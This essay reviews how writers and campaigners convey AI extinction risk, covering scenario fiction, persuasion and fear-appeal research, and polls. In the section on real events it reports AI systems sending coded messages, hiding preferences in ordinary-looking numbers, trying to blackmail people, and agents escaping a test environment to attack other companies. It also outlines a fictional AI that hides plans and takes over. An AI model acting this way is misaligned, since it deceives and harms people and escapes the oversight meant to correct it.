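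Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, told Jasmine Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to guess what would really happen. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* says it can be read as a forecast or as speculative fiction that spreads its authors' beliefs, and recommends reading it both ways.

In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland gives several reasons why AI 2027 has two endings. One was that a single ending might make the team look more certain than it was. The team also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment within a few months, but couldn't make the politics realistic.

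Readers can't tell from a story which events its authors consider likely. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, since keeping some alive would take few of its resources, and many of his co-authors were close to 50%. Nothing in the story that ends in extinction shows how uncertain they were.

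### What readers did with them

Nearly a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Vice President JD Vance later said he had read the scenario. But many readers, more than Lifland had expected, focused on the year in the title, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were later.

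The difference comes from how they built the story, which Max Harms of MIRI describes in *Thoughts on AI 2027* as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None is likely enough to enter the story, but if they are independent, there is about a 66% chance that at least one happens, and any of them could delay AI. Lifland now thinks the team should perhaps have included more wild events, although each would have given critics something else to call absurd.

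Critics challenged individual steps. Steve Newman argued that a single bottleneck in AI research would invalidate the forecast that superintelligence would arrive about a year after programming was automated. Wei Dai asked why the AI let people restrict it after they had caught it. Kokotajlo thought this was a good objection but did not change the story, because he could see several ways it might still make sense. Peter Johnson found that one forecasting model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from the abilities of "a sloth with an abacus". The team admitted building that part quickly and crudely, and later revised their model.

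These critics could be specific because *AI 2027* gave dates and numbers. One sceptic bet that it would prove less accurate than a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. But Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios other people wrote. Nobody could settle a similar bet on the Sable story, because its authors say it isn't a prediction.

Alexander found Sable's story unnecessarily dramatic. Every twist gives readers another chance to think "sounds kind of crazy", and he thought the authors had invented Sable's sudden gain in ability to fit their expectations. He isn't a neutral judge, because he worked on *AI 2027*. Still, the video channel AI in Context cut some plot points and made Sable more like existing AI when it retold the story, as it explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

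The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recommends the story to readers who doubt that a superintelligence could defeat us. Its reviewer never doubted that, because she has small children and easily sees through their plans. She wanted to know why companies couldn't build an AI that was brilliant at answering questions but had no long-term goals, and the story assumes that its AI has them.

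Another solution is to publish several scenarios together. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five, including some in which AI's abilities stop improving. This makes the uncertainty hard to miss, though readers may choose the scenario they already expected.

### Whether stories persuade

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard compared people who had read, heard or watched a story with people who hadn't. The average correlations were 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, so stories accounted for roughly 3–5% of the variation. Because the comparison was with people who had no story, it doesn't show that stories work better than arguments. A smaller meta-analysis of health messages by Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence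 on intentions.

Calling a story fiction may not stop it from changing what people believe. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had students read about a psychiatric patient who kills a girl in a shopping mall. Students who were more absorbed in the story agreed more with the beliefs it implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, and it made little difference whether they thought the story was true. Telling readers that Sable is only an example might therefore have little effect on the beliefs they take from the story.

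Readers may also connect an AI story with films they have seen. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially when reminded of those films. But people who already dislike these weapons may choose to watch such films, and someone can oppose autonomous weapons without believing that AI could cause extinction.

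There is less evidence that science fiction makes people disbelieve the warnings. Hardly anyone who rejected the extinction statement in the Rethink Priorities study attributed the fear to science fiction. But some newcomers do react this way. One wrote on a forum that the first scenarios they found had seemed too stupid to think about, including the "paperclip maximizer", an AI that turns everything into paperclips. They reconsidered after reading an argument that relied only on speed, memory and planning.

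### Stories about the reader's own life

Writers can also make a distant danger feel real by describing how it would affect the reader's own life. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that asks people about themselves and helps them write about what an event would do to them. They tested it on cuts to American science funding, with 1,007 people, and on a cyberattack on satellites, with 894. They didn't test it on risks from AI, but it might help there too, since most people haven't experienced these events either.

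Some participants spent six or seven minutes writing a personal story with the program, some read an expert's story, and others used the program to write about something unrelated. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the personal story moved people than each alternative.

| Topic | Measure | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | How close the issue felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
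| Science funding | Attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack | How close the issue felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite attack | Attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The issue felt closer to participants in both experiments, but attitudes changed much more in the one about satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If so, that is encouraging for someone writing about an unfamiliar risk. However, they measured responses immediately afterwards, and didn't test whether people understood the risk or thought it more likely.

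Details had mixed effects. In the science-funding story, people waited 14 months to see a specialist. Some participants said this detail made the story work, while others said it made the story unbelievable. Participants doubted plausibility more often in the satellite experiment ("a bit too doomsday to be believable"), yet their attitudes changed most there. So a story can persuade readers on average even if some of them complain that it is far-fetched. Other participants became so involved in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy.

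### Real events in place of fiction

McKee would rather authors extrapolate from documented events than invent a story. A reader can look up a real event, and it is much harder to dismiss as science fiction. The usual reply is that stories hold attention. Lifland says a scenario is more compelling to read to the end than an abstract argument and makes the danger feel more real.

When Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in 2025, The Argument could already cite AI systems that had sent each other coded messages and tried to blackmail people. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares recounted how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in 2026 and attacked other companies. Writers can now describe a real case of AI escaping and breaking into other people's computers instead of inventing one.

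| Step in Sable's story | What a writer can use |
|---|---|
| Sable hides plans in the public version | Models have passed on a favourite animal through what looked like ordinary numbers |
| It manipulates people | Models have tried to blackmail and threaten people |
| It escapes and hacks outsiders | OpenAI's agents did both in 2026 |
| It designs a new disease | Extrapolation |
| It takes over the economy and no longer needs people | Extrapolation |

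The real events don't show that these systems had lasting goals of their own, and none of the events ended in a takeover. A writer still has to explain how a more capable system could get from a break-in to control of the economy, the step readers are most likely to doubt. But a true account of the 2026 attack can hold readers' attention too. An author could tell it hour by hour, then make clear where the extrapolation begins.

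## How certain to sound, and what remedy to offer

A writer who extrapolates from real events has to decide how sure to sound about where they lead. Yudkowsky and Soares state their prediction with no "might" and no exceptions in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### What the title leaves out

In the text, Yudkowsky and Soares make the narrower claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. They say this isn't hyperbole, but they also say the situation isn't hopeless, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it.

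A reader can accept the text of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without believing its title. Suppose she is 95% sure that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, but puts the chance at only 20% for one built with better methods. If she thinks the builders are equally likely to use either, her estimate that everyone dies if anyone builds it is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5%. She should be very frightened, but her estimate is far below the certainty the title expresses.

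One reviewer, who used to work with the authors and recommends the book to laypeople, objects that they keep switching between the two claims. For the text to support the title, they would have to show either that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, or that the differences won't matter. He thinks they assume the second and barely defend it. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, researchers might have had decades of practice with weaker systems that misbehaved. He would have supported a weaker thesis, that nobody knows whether we would survive and that developers should have to show the chance of extinction is extremely low.

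Collier traces the gap to *fast takeoff*, the idea that AI will go from below human ability to far above it in a short time. Developers may then get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, whereas they get several if progress is gradual. She found two sentences on fast takeoff in the introduction and no defence of it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she doesn't accept this.

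A small change of wording can avoid the problem. 80,000 Hours turns the book's title into a question in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page of references for a video about the book. The page also lists several critiques.

### The case for bluntness

Before the book came out, Soares defended blunt warnings in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a person who sounds ashamed of worrying about extinction makes the worry seem shameful. He recalls a dinner where he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning they gave was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

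Soares also thinks that a modest request can undermine a grave warning. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the legislature passed but the governor vetoed, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. In Soares's view, politicians didn't expect people who thought everyone might die to ask only for reports, so they took the bill for an ordinary attempt to protect established companies from competitors. A friend who helped draft it concluded instead that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both explanations.

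His other evidence is the reaction to the book. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals; five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, gave the qualified statement. He says on the book's website that he doubts AI is on course to cause extinction but thinks the proposals deserve serious consideration, so even an endorsement doesn't show that the title convinced the endorser.

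Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. Other people had advised ControlAI to talk about current issues instead. However, ControlAI counted its own supporters, and lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more receptive than those who don't. Nobody gave a similar group of lawmakers a more cautious briefing to see whether it would win less support.

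Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what you believe, not saying it aggressively, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. Another specialist agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't. People who have held a belief for twenty years are likely to make that mistake.

### The case for caution, and the sceptics' case

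Many specialists put the chance of catastrophe nearer 5–30% than 99%, so they can't honestly use the book's title, however well it works. Each camp also tends to think its own message is better publicity, which may be partly wishful thinking.

Cautious writers worry about what a convinced reader will support. Collier argues that different stories of an AI takeover lead to different policies, so she doesn't welcome everything that draws attention to the risk. Someone who expects several years of visible trouble has good reason to pay for research on today's systems, while someone who expects a single AI to become unstoppable almost overnight has little.

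Overclaiming can also make readers trust a writer less, though perhaps only after they find an error. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge two witnesses in a mock trial. One was confident about everything, while the other admitted being unsure about a minor detail. People found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both had got the minor detail wrong. Then they found the witness who had admitted doubt more credible.

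If this carries over to books, a confident author does well until somebody catches a mistake. Readers can check dates and claims about current systems, even though nobody can check in advance whether everyone will die. *AI 2027* had this problem with the year in its title.

Sceptics think the confidence has no basis. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature. If that forecast rested only on the five-step argument, Yudkowsky would have to be about 99.9% sure of each step, given the ones before it, because 0.999⁵ is about 0.995. Few predictions about a technology that doesn't exist yet deserve that much confidence.

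Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, supplies sceptics with another argument. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI systems by hand, and concluded that such systems would end up with alien values. He now reaches the same conclusion partly because developers don't write them by hand. His defenders can reply that superintelligence is dangerous however people build it. If so, "grown, not crafted" is much weaker evidence for the conclusion than the book suggests, and a sceptic may fairly ask what observation would change Yudkowsky's mind.

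### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Blunt writers fear that readers will stop trusting or listening to someone who admits doubt. The fear about trust looks exaggerated. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. Some people read a figure alone, some read it with a numerical range, and others with only a statement that it was uncertain and could be higher or lower. The range reduced trust very little, while the vague statement reduced it more. The results were similar for contested subjects such as climate change and immigration, whatever people already believed about them.

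*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

Admitting weaknesses can even increase trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which students read news articles about cancer research, for instance on whether lycopene, a pigment in tomatoes, prevents prostate cancer. When the scientists pointed out the limitations of their own research, the students found them more trustworthy and no less expert.

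These results don't transfer neatly to AI. A range around an infection rate reflects how precisely it was measured, whereas estimates of AI risk differ because experts disagree about something nobody has measured. In a 2020 review of 48 studies, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges tended to have neutral or positive effects, but reports of disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. A writer who reports the disagreement about AI may therefore lose some trust.

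Telling people to care even if the chance of catastrophe is tiny may also suggest that the writer is using an enormous harm to excuse a weak argument. Soares thinks specialists who fall back on this line do a lot of damage, partly because hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance *is* tiny. An author who believes the chance is 10% could convey urgency without claiming certainty by giving that number and adding that nobody would board a plane with those odds.

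### Fear needs something to do

The research on *fear appeals*, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat, comes mostly from health campaigns. In 1992, Kim Witte proposed the most widely used account, the *extended parallel process model*. In this model, people first ask how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. They ignore the message if they aren't worried, but if they are, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes try to reduce the danger, which Witte called *danger control*. The rest try to reduce their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting the messenger. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of warnings about alcohol, uses her term *fear control* for this second response.

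The best-known test of fear appeals is the 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, which covered about 27,000 people. They changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, a fairly small effect. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something effective. Messages worked better when they asked for a single action, such as getting a vaccination, rather than a lasting change of habits.

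However, messages without a remedy still had a positive effect on average, and the researchers found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. The findings support offering a remedy, but not the stronger claim that frightening people without one makes things worse.

Critics dispute even the average benefit. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that Gerjo Kok and colleagues reopened an old argument by concluding that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. In 2013, Kok had worked with Gjalt-Jorn Peters and Robert Ruiter on a stricter meta-analysis, which included only experiments that varied threat and remedy separately and measured what people did. Threat changed behaviour only when people believed they could act on it. This result is closer to Witte's theory, but it rests on much less data because very few experiments qualified.

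The literature as a whole is weakest on how messages affect behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study had measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations than a plain version.

A frightening message can also make people fear the wrong thing. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. A frightening book about AI could similarly strengthen the belief that machines hate people.

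It is also not clear that hopeful messages are much better. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease persuaded people more than messages about the harms of failing to prevent it. But the difference was tiny and came mostly from studies of dental hygiene.

### What each remedy asks of a reader

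Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide halt. According to Transformer's reviewer, who calls the remedies draconian, an international authority would monitor every cluster of more than eight of 2024's best AI chips, and publishing research into more efficient AI techniques would become illegal. For comparison, companies train their leading models on tens of thousands of chips. Governments would enforce the treaty as they enforce other arms control, bombing data centres as a last resort, even if the country that owned them threatened nuclear war. One sympathetic reviewer wished the authors had covered this briefly and used the space to discuss how governments might come to agree.

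In *Uncontrollable*, McKee wants "safe AI innovation", in which development continues but people put much more effort into making it safe. The table compares what a newcomer would have to believe about each remedy. The comparison is an interpretation, since nobody has asked readers.

| A reader's question | International halt | Safe AI innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Would it work? | Yes, if every country complied | Only if safety improves as fast as AI does |
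| Could it happen? | Rival governments would have to agree | One company or legislature could begin |
| What can I do? | Talk to people, protest, vote, ask politicians to support a treaty | Support safety rules and the politicians who propose them |
| How would I know it was working? | A treaty and inspections | Hard to tell, since companies already call their products safe |

In Witte's terms, the halt is a strong remedy that an ordinary reader will feel unable to bring about. Safe innovation looks easier to achieve, but a reader who accepts the claim in the book's title has no reason to think it would be enough. A writer therefore can't choose the level of certainty and the remedy separately, because it looks absurd to answer certain extinction with annual reports or a remote possibility with bombing data centres. But a moderate estimate doesn't have to lead to a moderate remedy, since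 even a 10% chance of extinction could justify a halt.

Research on vaccines and smoking is only a rough guide here, because a vaccination protects the person who gets it whatever her neighbours do, while voting for a treaty gives a person no protection unless millions of others want one too. Volunteers who hand out leaflets about AI report that most people already dislike the technology, and that the hardest objection comes from people who think social change is impossible. A newcomer who had followed the subject since 2023 likewise wrote that people will engage with a light post about AI risk but lose interest when they see no way to influence it.

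An account of one person who wrote to a representative, and what happened next, would probably do more for such readers than another chapter on the danger. Writing a letter is also a single action, and requests for single actions worked better in Tannenbaum's studies.

### Slogans, coalitions and influencers

One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum counted nine emails about AI safety in a week, averaging 2,699 words each. He thought the book's title could have changed the public debate if other specialists hadn't weakened it with qualifications. He wants to frighten people first and explain the complications once they care. He is surely right that most voters will never read 2,699 words, but many people who hear a slogan will never hear the explanation. Those who do may feel misled, as the people in Tenney's experiment might have predicted.

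Others would rather start from what already worries people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, argues that specialists should join forces with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres. In March 2026, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew a few hundred people at most. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says the everyday complaints all stem from a few unaccountable people having enormous power.

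The policy commentator Anton Leicht opposes this plan, although he agrees that the movement is weak, writing in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that it lacks political leverage. He told Transformer's reporter that a popular movement might drop existential risk in favour of demands that draw crowds but make poor policy, such as a ban on new data centres, and that it could also waste the experts' credibility.

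A little evidence supports him. An organiser at the campaign group PauseAI used to think that people who joined over other issues would come to care about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI's material then went out to "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group of 80,000 people, and nobody took it up. The organiser now wants extinction at the centre of everything PauseAI does. One failed appeal to artists can't show that parents or workers would react the same way.

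Campaigners have also tried having people with their own audiences explain the risks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million. An episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

In July 2026, nearly 60 creators spent a month in Berkeley at a bootcamp that MIRI partly funded. According to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject. The organisers hoped that creators who became interested in AI for themselves would sound more sincere than creators following instructions. One participant with 1.3 million followers, who had mostly posted about hair and fashion, made a video about the attack by OpenAI's agents. Another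 got more than 6 million views by correcting exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use.

The investor Marc Andreessen called the project a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", shortly after his own firm had run an eight-week course for creators. A more specific worry is that the creators' freedom didn't produce much disagreement. The organisers said they would have welcomed videos against taking extinction seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of videos and saw none that took that position. The organisers hoped to get more views per dollar than they would from advertising, but views don't measure whether people understood anything, and a 15-second video has little time to explain both a threat and a remedy.

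### Despair and violence

In a post on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that survival was "unattainable" and announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Kraus treats the pessimism as real. Readers who believed it had no reason to write to a legislator or do anything else about AI. The book is nearly as grim about superintelligence, but it tells readers that people can still refuse to build it. Witte's model suggests that this makes a large difference to what readers do next.

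A few people may react more dangerously. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer also reports that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down.

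Transformer doubts that warnings reliably make people violent, since decades of alarming messages about climate change haven't led to the attacks on oil executives one might have expected. This offers some reassurance about typical listeners, but not about very rare ones. If one viewer in a million reacted violently, a video that reached 6 million people would produce six attackers, and no experiment on persuasion is nearly large enough to detect such a rare reaction.

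Witte's model doesn't cover this case well, because an attacker has found something he believes he can do. So telling readers to act isn't enough, and a writer also has to explain which actions could work. By the book's own argument, attacks on individual companies wouldn't work. If the danger comes from *anyone* building a superintelligence, stopping one company leaves all the others free to continue.

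## What tests of persuasion have found

Several experiments have tested whether people worry more about AI after hearing the arguments about its risks. Most were small, and the people who ran them often wanted the arguments to work. Nearly all measured whether people agreed, which is easier to measure than whether they understood. No experiment on persuasion is large enough to detect a reaction as rare as violence.

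### Ten arguments and one about music

While compiling its list of arguments for AI risk in 2024, AI Impacts tested them on the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or take away most of its power. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and made the estimate again.

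In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time, so the arguments may have had no effect.

In the first poll, where each argument came with a list of counterarguments, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. This is weak evidence, because 40 people is very few and AI Impacts didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments. But it suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares gained some agreement by moving many objections from their book to a website. A writer who mainly wants readers to understand the dispute shouldn't count a lower estimate as a failure.

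One of the eleven texts was a control. It was introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top for how compelling people found it. An author therefore learns very little from hearing that readers found an argument compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

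The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. The text said that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but the participants' own estimates averaged 24%. A commenter suggested that participants had therefore lowered their estimates to move closer to the experts. If so, they understood the argument. However, only about 45 people read each argument, too few for a reliable ranking.

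How people gave their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and others pressed a button for a range. Those who pressed buttons gave much lower estimates, perhaps because two of the buttons were for less than 1% and 1–5%, which made small numbers look like normal answers.

### An evening at Harvard

The nearest thing to a test of a popular book took place on 11 March 2026, when Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the book's case in 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and put counterarguments to him. Questions from the audience followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

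The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. A median can move up a whole 20-point band when just a few people in the middle change their answers.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have responded to the counterargument, raised on stage, that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing, but two people are far too few to tell.

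The result for newcomers is what we would expect if the arguments persuade people who haven't heard them. But newcomers may have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker, and audience members rated their earlier familiarity with the subject only after the event. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about it before, so the study provides almost no evidence about laypeople in the strict sense, the readers for whom most of the popular books are written.

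The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with this title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey had no matching second survey. Those 40 would include anyone who left unconvinced before completing the second survey.

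The study had no control group either. In the AI Impacts poll, more than a third of people changed their estimate after reading a single short argument, some raising it and others lowering it, so some of the change at Harvard could be noise or a wish to please. The organisers could easily have checked this by giving a random half of the audience the second survey before the talk.

Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book it was about, and co-wrote the paper measuring its effect. The paper discloses his role but doesn't list it among the limitations. His role doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the study. The wording probably also pushed the estimates up, because people were told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and only one of the seven answer bands was below 5%.

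### Articles, videos and three-minute texts

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Each group read a news article or watched a video about the danger of AI. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did.

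This increase of 6.8 points is about five times the one AI Impacts found. A news video is more vivid than a few lines of argument, which may explain the difference. But this study had no control group, so it can't show how much estimates would have risen if people had watched something else before answering again.

The Observatory also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction. It counted an item as effective for anyone who afterwards named AI for the first time or moved it up the list. By this measure, the items raised awareness in 40% of people on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. However, someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction can easily name AI without believing the video. The count also leaves out everyone who moved AI down the list. By the same method, AI Impacts could have reported only the 20% who raised their estimates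 and left out the 15% who lowered them.

In a follow-up study, the Existential Risk Observatory tested more articles and videos and added a scale of concern from 0 to 10. The original study didn't measure how long the effects lasted.

In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people each read one of four short texts. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. They spent an average of about three minutes on the text and questions together.

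Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and family. He asked people whether the reading had changed their concern, rather than measuring their opinions before and after. They could choose "less concerned", "no change", or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so the choices suggested which answer he expected. He used no control text, so we can't tell how many people would have reported more concern after reading about, say, AI and music.

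A story in which people gradually lose control of AI did best, and a text explaining how AI systems take their goals literally did worst. Wilson acknowledges that the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance. But he misreads an effect size of 0.228 as showing that the texts had a moderate impact on readers, when it measures how much the four texts differed from one another. The text about expert opinion came second here and last in the AI Impacts poll, so I would be reluctant to choose an argument based on either ranking.

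### Larger experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) avoided most of these problems in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They published their hypotheses in advance and assigned people to groups at random. Some saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

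The catastrophic headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings were higher than the control group's by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the difference was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. So a few headlines seem to have a small effect. The experiments didn't test whether a longer argument would have a larger one, or whether people understood why AI might be dangerous.

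Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the sceptical claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation. Bender and Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, are among those who have called for more attention to present harms and less to extinction. The experiments gave no consistent sign of distraction. In one, people who saw the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger follow-up didn't reproduce this. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophes. Critics can still reply that newspapers and legislatures have limited time, and that an experiment on individual readers can't show what those institutions neglect.

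Campaigners have also compared messages directly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four, drawn from a list of 18 messages on six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The abstract says existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

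This method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last even if it persuades everybody who reads it. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad sentence could lower the whole theme's score. Mental health, for example, scored poorly largely because of a single line about a chatbot therapist. The test measured what people found compelling, not what they did afterwards. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected that worry with political action.

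Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so most people will probably dismiss a message as stark as Yudkowsky and Soares's title. The experiments on belief don't show this. Hoes and Gilardi's readers became slightly more worried, and none of the Harvard newcomers became less so. But people can believe a warning and still do nothing about it. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues.

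### Agreement without understanding

None of these studies gave people a whole book to read, and none checked whether they could explain the argument afterwards.

| Study | Comparison | Closest thing to a test of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | An argument about music | Asked people whether they understood |
| Kestin and Soares | None | None |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first study | None | Whether people named AI as a cause of extinction |
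| Wilson | None without a text about AI risk | None |
| Hoes and Gilardi | People who saw no headlines | None |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages on other themes | None |

Hou and colleagues asked comprehension questions in their experiment on human-like language, but used them to exclude careless readers. Field's reading test on people with machine-learning experience measured only their reactions.

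A person can agree for a bad reason. Someone who comes away from a talk thinking that computers will get angry may raise her estimate of the risk just as much as someone who followed the argument about planning. The deficit model predicts that people who understand more will agree more, so testing it requires measuring both understanding and agreement. So far, researchers have mostly measured agreement.

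### Whether the books moved national opinion

A book could change its readers' minds without changing a national poll. If half a million Americans read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and all of them became worried because of it, the share of the roughly 270 million American adults who are worried would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. A book can move national opinion only if it also reaches people who don't read it, through interviews, news coverage and conversation.

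Two series of polls cover the period before and after publication. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many people named AI, without prompting, among three events that could cause human extinction within a century.

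| Date | More concerned than excited | Named AI as a possible cause of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | 7% |
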